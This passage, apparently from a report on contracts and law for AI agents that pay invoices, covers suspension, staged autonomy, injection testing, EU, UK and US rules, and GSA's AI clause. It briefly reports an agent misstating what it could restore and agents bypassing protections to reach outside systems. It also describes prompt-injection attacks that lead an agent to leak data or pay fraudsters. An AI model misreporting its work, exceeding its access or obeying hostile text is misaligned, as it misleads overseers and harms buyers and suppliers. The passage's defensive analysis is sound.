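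The buyer's best way to suspend the agent is a control it operates itself, such as cancelling the agent's credentials at the bank. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and the model. The vendor should promise to stop all activity on its side within, say, 15 minutes of the buyer's instruction, and to freeze queued payments. The contract should also state that the buyer never breaches it by suspending the agent in good faith.

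Some stops have to be automatic because there may be nobody watching. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe two research agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The team running them found out from a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan propose technical limits on an agent's spending, running time and tool use, with the run ending when the agent reaches any one of them. A limit on the invoice agent's hourly payment attempts would work the same way.

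Rollback can mean returning to an earlier version of the agent or undoing what the agent has done, and the contract has to cover both. Song recommends rolling back the whole release together, since nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions. The vendor could promise to keep the last approved release available for 90 days. If the model developer has withdrawn the old model, the agent should return to an earlier stage of autonomy, with clerks doing more of the work.

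Restoring an earlier version of the software won't recover money the agent has already sent. Within a few hours of a suspension, the vendor should give the buyer a list of every payment, message and ledger change since the agent last worked correctly, so that the buyer can correct the ledger and ask its bank to recall payments. The Replit case is a good reason to rehearse this before stage 4, because the agent incorrectly reported what it could restore.

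### The case against gates

Gates cause delay. Based on the figures in the table, the invoice agent needs about ten months of a two-year contract to reach the last stage. A vendor can fairly say that the buyer is paying for automation it isn't using. Trial runs on last year's invoices could shorten the first stage, but they wouldn't show how clerks behave.

The last gate may also cost more than it saves. Suppose 4,000 of the buyer's 10,000 invoices are for less than $500, and a clerk spends two minutes approving each. Stage 4 would save about 133 hours a year, worth roughly $5,300 at $40 an hour. A single 40-hour adaptive test at $200 an hour would cost $8,000, so this buyer should keep the agent at stage 3. A company with 200,000 small invoices would save about $267,000 a year and could afford several tests. Smaller buyers can therefore leave stage 4 out of their contracts and avoid the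 hardest negotiation.

Another complaint is that the thresholds are arbitrary. The exact number is a choice, but the parties can base it on the loss the buyer could accept. By the statistical rule used for injection tests, 5,000 submissions with no wrong supplier suggest an error rate below about 0.06%. Over 4,000 small payments a year, that would mean at most two or three mistakes, costing no more than about $1,200 before any recovery. A buyer that could tolerate ten times that loss could open the gate after 500 submissions.

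The most serious objection is that a good record on ordinary invoices is weak evidence of how an agent will handle attacks. If only ten of the 5,000 invoices were hostile, the agent has faced only ten attacks, and nobody may know which invoices those were. A patient fraudster could also send small, honest invoices for months and attack once the agent has been given more autonomy. The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose has the same gap. It gives the agent a helper and finds the least help the agent needs to reach a set accuracy. Unless the test included a hostile invoice, an agent that would obey one could still reach that accuracy without help and earn the highest level.

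For this reason, the table requires an adaptive injection test as well as an operating record, and keeps the limits on accounts and amounts at every stage. The record provides evidence about ordinary errors, which are also expensive, and the test provides evidence about known kinds of attack. Against unknown kinds, the buyer's only protections are the $5,000 daily limit and the list of confirmed accounts.

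Gates can also turn into a formality. A finance director who has promised savings to the board will be reluctant to refuse an agent's promotion, and even more reluctant to reverse one. Expiry dates help because someone must then decide to keep the permission. Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong whose payroll agent appears in IMDA's cases, issues the agent new authority for each monthly payroll, capped at total base salaries plus a margin. Hardware blocks anything above the cap. If the human resources director forgets to renew the authority, the agent cannot pay anyone.

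### Data that would show whether stages reduce harm

Nobody has yet published a comparison of losses between staged and unstaged deployments. A simple comparison would mislead, because companies that write careful gates probably also check their bank statements and train their clerks. A fair trial would randomly assign when agents are promoted, among buyers willing to accept either schedule.

Serious losses are rare, so such a trial would have to be large. If 1% of buyers without stages lost money to an attack each year and stages halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Planting harmless attacks would produce results sooner. Researchers could count how many the agents obeyed and how many led to an attempted payment, and measure how long buyers took to notice.

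A large vendor could test the value of human approval more cheaply by still sending a random half of the payments that qualify for stage 4 to a clerk. With 1,000 customers like the one above, it would have 4 million small payments a year. If 0.05% were wrong, the half without approval would contain about 1,000 wrong payments. Comparing that with the number that got past the clerks in the other half would show how many errors people catch and how much staff time each catch takes.

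For each deployment, the records would need to include the date of each promotion and demotion, the number of invoices at each stage, the agent's version, and all losses and near misses. If losses clustered in the weeks after promotion, that would mean agents were being promoted too early. If losses instead followed model updates, buyers should spend less on long probation periods and more on retesting. If agents at stage 4 lost no more than agents at stage 3, after allowing for the size of the payments, the clerks' approval would be adding little, and buyers would do better to spend the money on tighter limits on accounts and amounts.

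## What data protection and cybersecurity law already require

The law already requires part of what buyers negotiate over. Data protection law in the EU and the UK, EU cybersecurity law and New York's rules for financial companies generally require some security testing and quick notice of serious incidents. None of them names prompt injection, sets a maximum attack success rate or explains how to sanitise text before a language model acts on it. Buyers and vendors are almost entirely free to negotiate staged autonomy for an agent that pays invoices, but the law limits how far a company can remove people from decisions about individuals.

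### Processor contracts and security measures

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018, and the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both protect information about living people. They cover the name and email address of a limited company's accounts clerk and the bank details of a plumber who trades alone, but not the company's own account number. Any agent that reads a company mailbox will handle some personal data, so the buyer needs a data processing agreement with the vendor.

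Article 28 lists what that agreement must contain. The vendor may process personal data only on the buyer's documented instructions. It must take the security measures that Article 32 requires, help the buyer with breach notices and impact assessments, and delete or return the data at the end of the service. It must also give the buyer the information needed to show compliance and allow audits. The vendor therefore cannot refuse the buyer an audit right over personal data, though the two may still disagree about whether a shared report is enough.

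A vendor that sends supplier emails to a model developer also needs the buyer's authorisation and must impose the same data protection duties on the developer. If the developer fails to perform them, the vendor remains fully liable to the buyer. When the buyer has given a general authorisation, the vendor must announce any new subcontractor in advance so that the buyer can object. This rule applies when the vendor switches developers, but not when it moves to a new model from the same developer. The second change is more likely to alter how the agent responds to a hostile invoice, so the buyer still has to negotiate notice of model updates.

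Prompt injection complicates the vendor's duty to process data only on the buyer's instructions. Suppose text in an invoice causes the agent to email supplier data to a stranger. The buyer could argue that the vendor processed the data without instructions. The vendor would answer that it ran the agent as agreed, on a mailbox the buyer chose, and that a criminal caused the disclosure. The parties can avoid this dispute by adding a sentence to the data processing agreement stating that nothing in outside content counts as the buyer's instruction.

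Article 32 of the GDPR applies directly to both buyer and vendor. Each must take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The article's examples include "a process for regularly testing, assessing and evaluating" those measures. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers would struggle to justify never testing it with malicious emails. But the article sets no standard for the tests, so only a regulator or court could find a vendor's process too weak.

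In a 2023 case about an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. When the controller buys a hosted agent, the vendor holds much of the evidence for this. The buyer therefore has a good legal reason to insist on full test reports, because the vendor's marketing claims alone would be weak evidence in court.

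### Impact assessments and automated decisions

Article 35 requires the controller to assess the risks to people before starting any processing likely to put them at high risk, particularly with new technology. A hiring agent that ranks applicants almost certainly needs such an assessment. Whether the invoice agent needs one is less clear, because most of what it reads concerns companies. The buyer should probably do one anyway, since it has to think through the same risks to set the agent's permissions.

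The controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes, which could happen if the agent starts releasing payments that a clerk used to approve, or if it moves to a new model. This review is the closest thing in data protection law to an autonomy gate, but it is much weaker because the controller carries it out itself and the law sets no pass mark. The vendor must help with the review, so the buyer can use it to demand new evidence before an agent moves up a stage.

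The rules on automated decisions are stricter, but they protect only individuals. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, a company may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person by solely automated means, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Rejecting a job applicant can have effects this significant, but paying a supplier's invoice rarely will.

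A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer who never disagrees. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. A recruiter who approves 200 of a hiring agent's rejections in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, and a court could well conclude that the agent had made the decisions. Planted errors, like those for the accounts clerks, would be useful evidence here too.

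The UK relaxed its rules on solely automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. A company may now generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tight restrictions remain where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An employer could therefore let a hiring agent reject applicants on its own in London under conditions that would not satisfy the law in Paris. A contract that covers both cities should give the agent different permissions in each.

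The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025, the Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The proposal isn't law, so a buyer should not plan a stage of autonomy around it.

### The ICO on agents and responsibility

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, commented on AI agents on 8 October 2026. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that acting with autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". He was responding partly to reports of agents that had bypassed protections and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute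 about recent tests and deployments.

On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document with six themes: data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. For each theme, the ICO describes the problem, sets out its expectations and asks how organisations cope. It uses "must", "should" and "could" in fixed senses to separate legal requirements from good practice.

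The document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The code may arrive halfway through a two-year contract signed now, so a buyer can include a clause that obliges the vendor to help it meet the code within a set time and states who pays for the changes.

Earlier decisions are consistent with Nevinson's statement. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood model was the cause, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument. Reed and colleagues conclude that choosing to use an agent is itself a decision about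 how to process data, so the controller is responsible for what the agent does.

A contract does not discharge that responsibility. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, the ICO found that agents create no new set of data protection requirements in that field and that a company cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agent run its campaigns. The ICO also tells companies to obtain evidence about their suppliers' data sources, purposes and controls, and not to rely on "contract-based assurances alone". It was applying the same accountability rule that covers an agent handling accounts payable. A warranty that the agent is secure would give little protection to a buyer who never asked the vendor for evidence.

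The ICO had also looked at agents in January, and its report warned of attackers inserting false information into a system's memory, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. One hostile email could then affect a payment a month later, so a test clause should include attacks spread over several sessions. Lewis Silkin (2026) adds that the ICO sees a place for "agentic controls", such as monitoring, permissions and authentication, and that it invites developers to use its free advice service.

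### Contract terms for financial companies

Financial firms in the EU have much less to negotiate, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires many of the terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. Those requirements would normally cover a contract for a hosted agent.

Every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier processes data, set service levels, provide for the return of data and specify how the firm can terminate. The supplier must help with any incident related to its service, either free or at a price fixed in advance, and must cooperate with the firm's regulators.

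Stronger terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The supplier must accept precise performance targets, report developments that might affect its service, and test its contingency plans. The firm gets rights of access, inspection and audit, and an exit plan with a transition period. Where regulators require the firm to undergo threat-led penetration testing, a simulated attack that copies the methods of real criminals, the supplier must take part. The firm can cite this duty if the supplier's standard terms forbid customers from bypassing a product's safeguards.

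A bank's obligations under DORA therefore depend heavily on whether it classifies its agent as supporting a critical function. An agent that releases customers' payments probably supports one, while an agent that pays the bank's own stationery bills probably does not. If the function is critical, the bank can tell a reluctant vendor that the bank may not legally sign without an audit clause. DORA also requires yearly testing of systems that support critical functions, but it leaves the content of the tests to the firm. It does not specify tests with invoices that contain malicious instructions, or a maximum failure rate.

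New York relies more on the financial company's judgement. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, covers banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. The department last amended it in 2023, and the last of those changes took effect in November 2025. A covered company needs a written policy on outside suppliers, including guidelines on due diligence, contractual protections or both. The guidelines address subjects including access controls, encryption, notice of incidents and warranties about the supplier's security. Unlike DORA, the regulation does not dictate the contract clauses, so two New York insurers could buy the same agent on quite different terms.

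Part 500 also requires yearly penetration tests and audit trails. It comes closer to requiring sanitisation than the other laws discussed here, because companies must have controls against malicious code, including email filters that block malicious content. An insurer could read this as a reason to filter what its agent receives. But an ordinary email filter might comply even if it let through a polite request to change bank details, since the request contains no code.

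### Supply chains and products

The EU's second Network and Information Security Directive, NIS2, covers sectors beyond finance, such as energy, health, transport and digital services. It mostly applies to medium-sized and large organisations. As a directive, it takes effect through national laws, which governments had to pass by October 2024. Many were late, so a buyer has to check which rules are in force in each country where it operates.

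NIS2 requires covered organisations to manage cybersecurity risks, including those in their relationships with direct suppliers. They must consider each supplier's particular vulnerabilities and the quality of its security practices. A hospital that buys an invoice agent should ask how the vendor handles prompt injection, though the directive does not list the contract terms it must obtain. Because the duty concerns direct suppliers, the hospital's examination may stop at the vendor unless a flow-down clause lets it learn about the model developer. A larger vendor may itself be covered by NIS2, for example as a cloud provider.

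The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers rather than buyers. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to perform its functions. An invoice agent that the buyer uses only through a web browser is probably outside the Act. If the vendor supplies a program for the buyer to install alongside its ledger, the Act may cover both the program and the cloud service behind it.

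As adopted in 2024, the Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings, record relevant internal activity, test security regularly and repair vulnerabilities without delay. Secure defaults could matter a good deal to buyers of agents, because a vendor that ships an agent with payment approval switched off would have to justify the choice.

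The Act is written for flaws that can be repaired, so it fits prompt injection poorly. It requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, subject to a risk assessment. If every current language model has the underlying weakness, a literal reading would keep every agent built on one off the market. Regulators are more likely to look at specific attack routes, such as an agent's ability to load images from any address, and to accept the remaining risk if the design limits the damage.

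### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has the most relevant wording but the least immediate force. Its main security duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not normally apply to the invoice agent, but a hiring agent would have to meet them.

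Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its provider must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden instruction in a CV fits that description well. The similar wording in the European Commission's model clauses comes from this article. The provider can choose among filters, training and limits on the agent's access.

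Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. The Act thus makes one upstream contract compulsory, between the vendor and a supplier such as its model developer. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

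Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that the input data under its control are suitable, monitor operation and keep logs for at least six months. The organisation must also suspend the system when there is reason to think it may pose a risk. Reed and colleagues call this last duty absolute and regard most of the others as duties of care. In practice, the organisation needs the kill switch that buyers request to be able to suspend a high-risk agent.

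None of the three articles applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. The regulation postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Some published guidance still gives August 2026 as the starting date.

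Even after the postponement ends, a stand-alone system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 will be subject to the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A vendor could sell a hiring agent in 2026 and argue for years that each update was minor. A buyer who wants Article 15's protection sooner has to copy its requirements into the contract, along with a list of the changes that count as substantial.

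Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give information to companies that build on those models. Since August 2026, a system that deals directly with people must generally make clear that it is an AI. An invoice agent that answers suppliers' emails should identify itself as an AI unless that is obvious.

### How the clauses match the duties

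In this table, "required" means the law obliges the buyer, the vendor or both, in general terms, to take this kind of measure. "Supporting" means the clause would help a company meet a broader duty, and "absent" means the law contains nothing close to the clause.

| Law | Testing | Sanitisation | Staged autonomy | Logging | Incident notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Required, as appropriate to the risk | Supporting | Supporting, through impact assessments and limits on automated decisions | Supporting | Required |
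| DORA | Required | Supporting | Supporting, through controls on system changes | Required | Required |
| NIS2 | Supporting | Supporting | Absent | Supporting | Required |
| Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | Required | Supporting | Absent | Required | Required since September 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems from December 2027 | Required | Supporting | Supporting, through human oversight | Required | Required for serious incidents |
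| New York's Part 500 | Required | Supporting | Absent | Required | Required |

The table can help a buyer decide where to use its bargaining power. A buyer should not have to pay extra for basic notice of a data breach or a general duty to test, because the law already requires both of a vendor that handles personal data. An adaptive test with a threshold for each of the attacker's goals goes well beyond what any of these laws requires, so the vendor can fairly ask for something in return. A buyer outside finance and hiring has almost no legal argument for autonomy gates and must rely on commercial arguments.

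### One leak and its deadlines

Suppose an invoice containing a prompt injection reaches the original invoice agent on a Monday. The agent emails a file on 400 suppliers to a stranger, including the names and bank details of 60 sole traders. The vendor's security team confirms the leak at 09:00 on Tuesday and tells the buyer at 15:00. The number of authorities the buyer must notify depends on what kind of company it is.

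| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR or UK GDPR | Vendor to buyer | Without undue delay after 09:00 on Tuesday |
| GDPR or UK GDPR | Buyer to the data protection regulator | 15:00 on Friday, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR or UK GDPR | Buyer to the sole traders, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| NIS2, if it covers the buyer and the incident is significant | Buyer to the national authority or response team | Early warning by 15:00 on Wednesday, fuller notice by 15:00 on Friday, final report a month after that notice |
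| DORA, if the buyer is a financial firm and classifies the incident as major | Buyer to its financial regulator | Within 4 hours of classifying it and normally by 15:00 on Wednesday, an update within 72 hours of that notice, final report a month after the update |
| Part 500, if the buyer has a New York licence and the event qualifies | Buyer to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the buyer determines that a reportable incident occurred |
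| Cyber Resilience Act, if the agent is a covered product and the leak exploited a vulnerability in it | Vendor to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning by 09:00 on Wednesday, fuller notice by 09:00 on Friday, final report within 14 days of a fix |

A bank would follow DORA's reporting rules instead of those in NIS2, but would still have to notify the data protection regulator. In its presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission acknowledges that companies may have to report one event to several authorities in different countries, and proposes a single entry point for reports. Until that exists, the buyer needs a list of its regulators and their forms before an incident occurs.

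Under European guidance, the buyer's 72 hours normally start when the vendor informs it of the breach, so the buyer could still file on time even if the vendor waited two weeks. A contractual deadline is valuable mainly because the stranger can use the bank details while the vendor waits, for example to send convincing false invoices in the sole traders' names. "Without undue delay" is too vague for that purpose. The contract could require notice within 12 hours of a reasonable suspicion, with the facts to follow. The three-day limit suggested earlier for announcing a bypass of the vendor's filters would be far too long for an actual leak.

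The buyer's report to the regulator must describe the breach, its likely consequences, the response, and roughly how many people and records it affected. The buyer will probably need the agent's logs to establish that the file contained 60 sole traders and which email caused the leak. The law lets the buyer supply details in stages, so missing logs need not make the first notice late, but they would probably leave later ones incomplete.

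If the agent leaks nothing but pays $88,000 to a fraudster posing as a limited company, there may be no breach of personal data and so no duty to notify under the GDPR. For most large companies, the loss would also be too small to count as a significant incident. For cloud providers and similar digital companies under NIS2, for instance, the Commission has set the financial threshold at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The vendor might then have no statutory duty to tell the buyer anything, so buyers of invoice agents depend most heavily on the contract for this kind of loss, which is the one they fear most.

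The EU's 72-hour deadline may change. The Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours and requiring a report only when the risk to people is high, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises as a way to focus on more serious breaches. In the example, the buyer would have until 15:00 on Saturday. It would probably still have to report, because leaked bank details expose people to fraud, but it would not have to report a leak of two work email addresses. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that the Council was heading into talks with the Parliament, so the 72-hour deadline still applies. Contracts should refer to "the deadline in force" and set a separate deadline,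 in hours, for the vendor.

### Roles that a contract cannot change

Under data protection law, the controller is the company that actually makes the decisions about the data, and a contract cannot change that. If the vendor uses the buyer's supplier emails to train its own models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use, even if the agreement calls it a processor. The people whose data it used never signed the agreement and shouldn't lose their rights because of it. The contract can still state who runs the tests, who drafts the breach notice and who pays if a supplier sues.

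The same reasoning applies to the buyer. It can pay the vendor to handle every step of a breach notice, but the regulator will pursue the buyer if the notice is late. The buyer can then claim under the contract for losses caused by the vendor's delay, although some legal systems may not let a company pass on a regulator's fine. DORA explicitly keeps a financial firm fully responsible for compliance when it uses outside suppliers.

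Under the AI Act, a company that buys an AI agent can become its provider, sometimes without noticing. A recruitment firm may become the provider, and take on the duties in Article 15, if it puts its own name on a high-risk hiring agent or substantially modifies one. The same may happen to a company that adapts a general office agent to screen applicants. The Act lets a contract allocate the provider's obligations differently in the case of rebranding, but not when a company modifies or repurposes the system. Before changing what an agent is used for, a buyer should therefore check whether the change would make the buyer its provider.

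Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, describe how a software company in Nairobi may have no duties under the Act and still have to produce test results and accept audits because its contract with a European customer requires them. The contract creates obligations to that customer but does not bring the company under every duty in the Act. If the company breaks the contract, the customer can sue, but a European regulator may have no power over the company. Okoro and Radeljić also caution buyers against accepting a vendor's own classification of a system without question, because how a buyer deploys the system can affect how the law treats it.

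### Whether suppliers need direct duties

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it already covers what an agent does with personal data, regardless of how the software works. The ICO rejected autonomy as an excuse without needing a new statute. Processors have their own security duties under Article 32, so a regulator can act against a vendor without going through its customers. Regulators can also influence model developers under current law. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes a programme that began in 2025 with 11 developers, ten of which have since made or promised changes. However, those changes mostly concerned transparency, people's rights over their data and checks on safeguards, and no reported commitment deals with hostile instructions in documents.

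Reed and colleagues doubt that placing responsibility at the end of the chain is enough. The GDPR's duties look absolute, but regulators publish guidance and tend to be more lenient with companies that follow it. The resulting standard is something like due diligence, which is more than reasonable care and less than a guarantee. A buyer can meet it by choosing a vendor carefully and reading its reports, even though the weakness remains in a model that neither company trained. Reed and colleagues also see a perverse incentive for companies that fear penalties to monitor less, because close monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem. A contract that specifies in advance which logs must be kept gives them less freedom to do so.

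Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act on different grounds. They argue that agents strain three of its assumptions: that a provider can define a system at the time of sale, that the system's risks stay fairly stable and that each company's role is clear. Their example is an agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's experiments. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. An assessment before sale would have covered the agent's performance in the offices and missed its failures at the newspaper. They also doubt that duties to disclose information down the chain can fix how responsibility is divided among many companies.

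There are precedents for regulating suppliers directly. DORA lets EU authorities oversee technology companies that are critical to the financial system, and Reed and colleagues expected the UK to designate major AI providers under a similar regime by the end of 2026. Both regimes address the risk of many firms depending on one supplier. They would cover a large model developer or cloud company, but probably not a start-up that sells invoice agents to 1,000 small businesses, which are the buyers with the least power to negotiate.

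A direct duty to resist prompt injection would need an agreed way to measure resistance, and none exists. The AI Act set duties before the technical standards were ready, and Orrick lists the difficulty of producing those standards among the reasons for the Act's postponement. A law that set a maximum attack success rate today would probably refer to a fixed list of attacks, and vendors would train their agents to resist those particular attacks.

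Disclosure duties are easier to justify because they don't require lawmakers to set a threshold. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to inform affected users about actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. If that duty had covered hosted agents, Microsoft's customers would have had a right to some warning if criminals had exploited EchoLeak before it was fixed. Lawmakers could also require vendors to report test results in a common format and announce model changes in advance. Each report or announcement would serve all of a vendor's customers, and a company that pays $60,000 a year would get information that only large buyers can now obtain. Buyers would still have to decide how much their agents may pay, and to whom, because no supplier knows enough about a buyer's business to make that decision.

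## What terms buyers obtain and who bears the loss

Vendors publish their standard terms, but companies rarely publish the contracts they sign, so it is easier to find out what vendors offer than what buyers obtain. *AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%* (Blake, 2026) reports that TermScout, a contract-analysis company, reviewed AI vendors' agreements in March 2025 and found that 92% claimed rights over customers' data beyond what the service needed. A vendor with such a clause might train its models on the supplier emails its invoice agent reads.

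The 92% figure is about data, not about who pays when an agent sends money to a fraudster. Blake does not give the number of contracts, or the shares that include liability caps, promises to comply with the law, or indemnities. He says only that many contracts cap the vendor's liability and disclaim indemnities for intellectual property claims. The figure also describes vendors' default terms, so it would not change if a buyer had the data clause struck out. To measure what buyers obtain, a researcher would need each vendor's first draft and the signed contract.

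The US government has left an unusually full public record of one such negotiation.

### How the US government's clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that US federal agencies use to buy goods and services. In 2026 it wrote clause 552.239-7001 to govern AI purchases, and published two drafts before the final version.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to every contract for AI capabilities. It made contractors responsible for any company whose AI they used, even if that company was not a subcontractor. It banned foreign AI components and barred the AI from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies. Read literally, the rule on refusals might have prohibited a vendor's filter against hostile documents. The AI also had to follow "unbiased AI principles", rules on truthfulness and political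 neutrality. If the government ended the contract because the AI had broken them, the contractor owed the reasonable cost of decommissioning the system, with no cap.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates that draft to 6 March. Within three weeks, GSA had postponed it and given industry until 3 April to comment, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

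GSA published a revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts. The revision covered only language models that process government data, replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models, and sorted suppliers into four roles, each with its own flow-down clause. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that these duties would reach companies that had never signed the main contract.

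Responsibility for other companies' models became one of the main disputes. Palantir, whose platform runs models from other developers, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's model and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may never handle government data. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports both positions. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. BSA, a software industry association, wanted to exempt service providers unless they ran custom systems for the government. If GSA had accepted all these objections, nobody would have been responsible for a freely downloadable model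 running on a commercial platform.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) proposed a safe harbour that would protect a contractor from liability if it failed to comply because a model provider refused to change its terms, disclose information or cooperate. The Coalition is right that contractors often have no power over large model providers. But the proposal would also protect a contractor that had knowingly chosen an uncooperative provider, and it would leave the government with the loss.

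GSA issued the final version of its AI acquisition policy at the end of September. Government data became the main test of who must accept the duties (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Purchases of language-model products, including agents, that handle government data |
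| Other companies' models | Contractor answers for every provider | Separate duties for four supply-chain roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data; the main contractor stays responsible |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, even over click-through terms |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
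| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | No limit | Capped, and only after notice and a chance to fix the fault | At most 25% of the affected order |

The clause is a "class deviation", a change that GSA can apply before completing formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new solicitations on 19 October. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows an official to add such a change to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the contractor something in return.

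### What the clause would do for an invoice agent

Suppose a federal agency bought the invoice agent under the final clause. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists agentic systems among the products covered, provided the language model is a material feature and government data goes in or comes out. The invoice agent meets that description. Because the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, the vendor could not weaken the agency's rights by revising its online terms.

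The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes it less accurate. An update that made the agent easier to hijack would arguably qualify. But Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency gets no advance warning. An agent that processes 10,000 invoices a year would read about 190 in that week. A contractor that never tests for prompt injection might not identify the change.

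The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. A payment to a fraudster isn't necessarily a violation, because the contractor may have kept every safeguard it promised. The March draft required the contractor to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours and give daily updates until it was resolved. A private buyer would do better to copy the March wording.

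The agency's right to test is more valuable. It may run its own automated assessments of the model for safety and any other factor it chooses. According to Zava, these can cover the system as the agency's staff use it. The agency could therefore test the agent with hostile invoices without the contractual risk that vendors' ordinary terms create. In March the contractor had to provide tools for such tests, but now it only has to make its best efforts to do so. The agency can also suspend the agent at any time, so if money is leaving the account, it doesn't have to prove a fault first.

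For agentic systems, the contractor must supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, including the sources it retrieved. This summary could help the agency find the invoice that misled the agent. But the duty covers only what the system records, so the summary will omit any steps the system failed to record.

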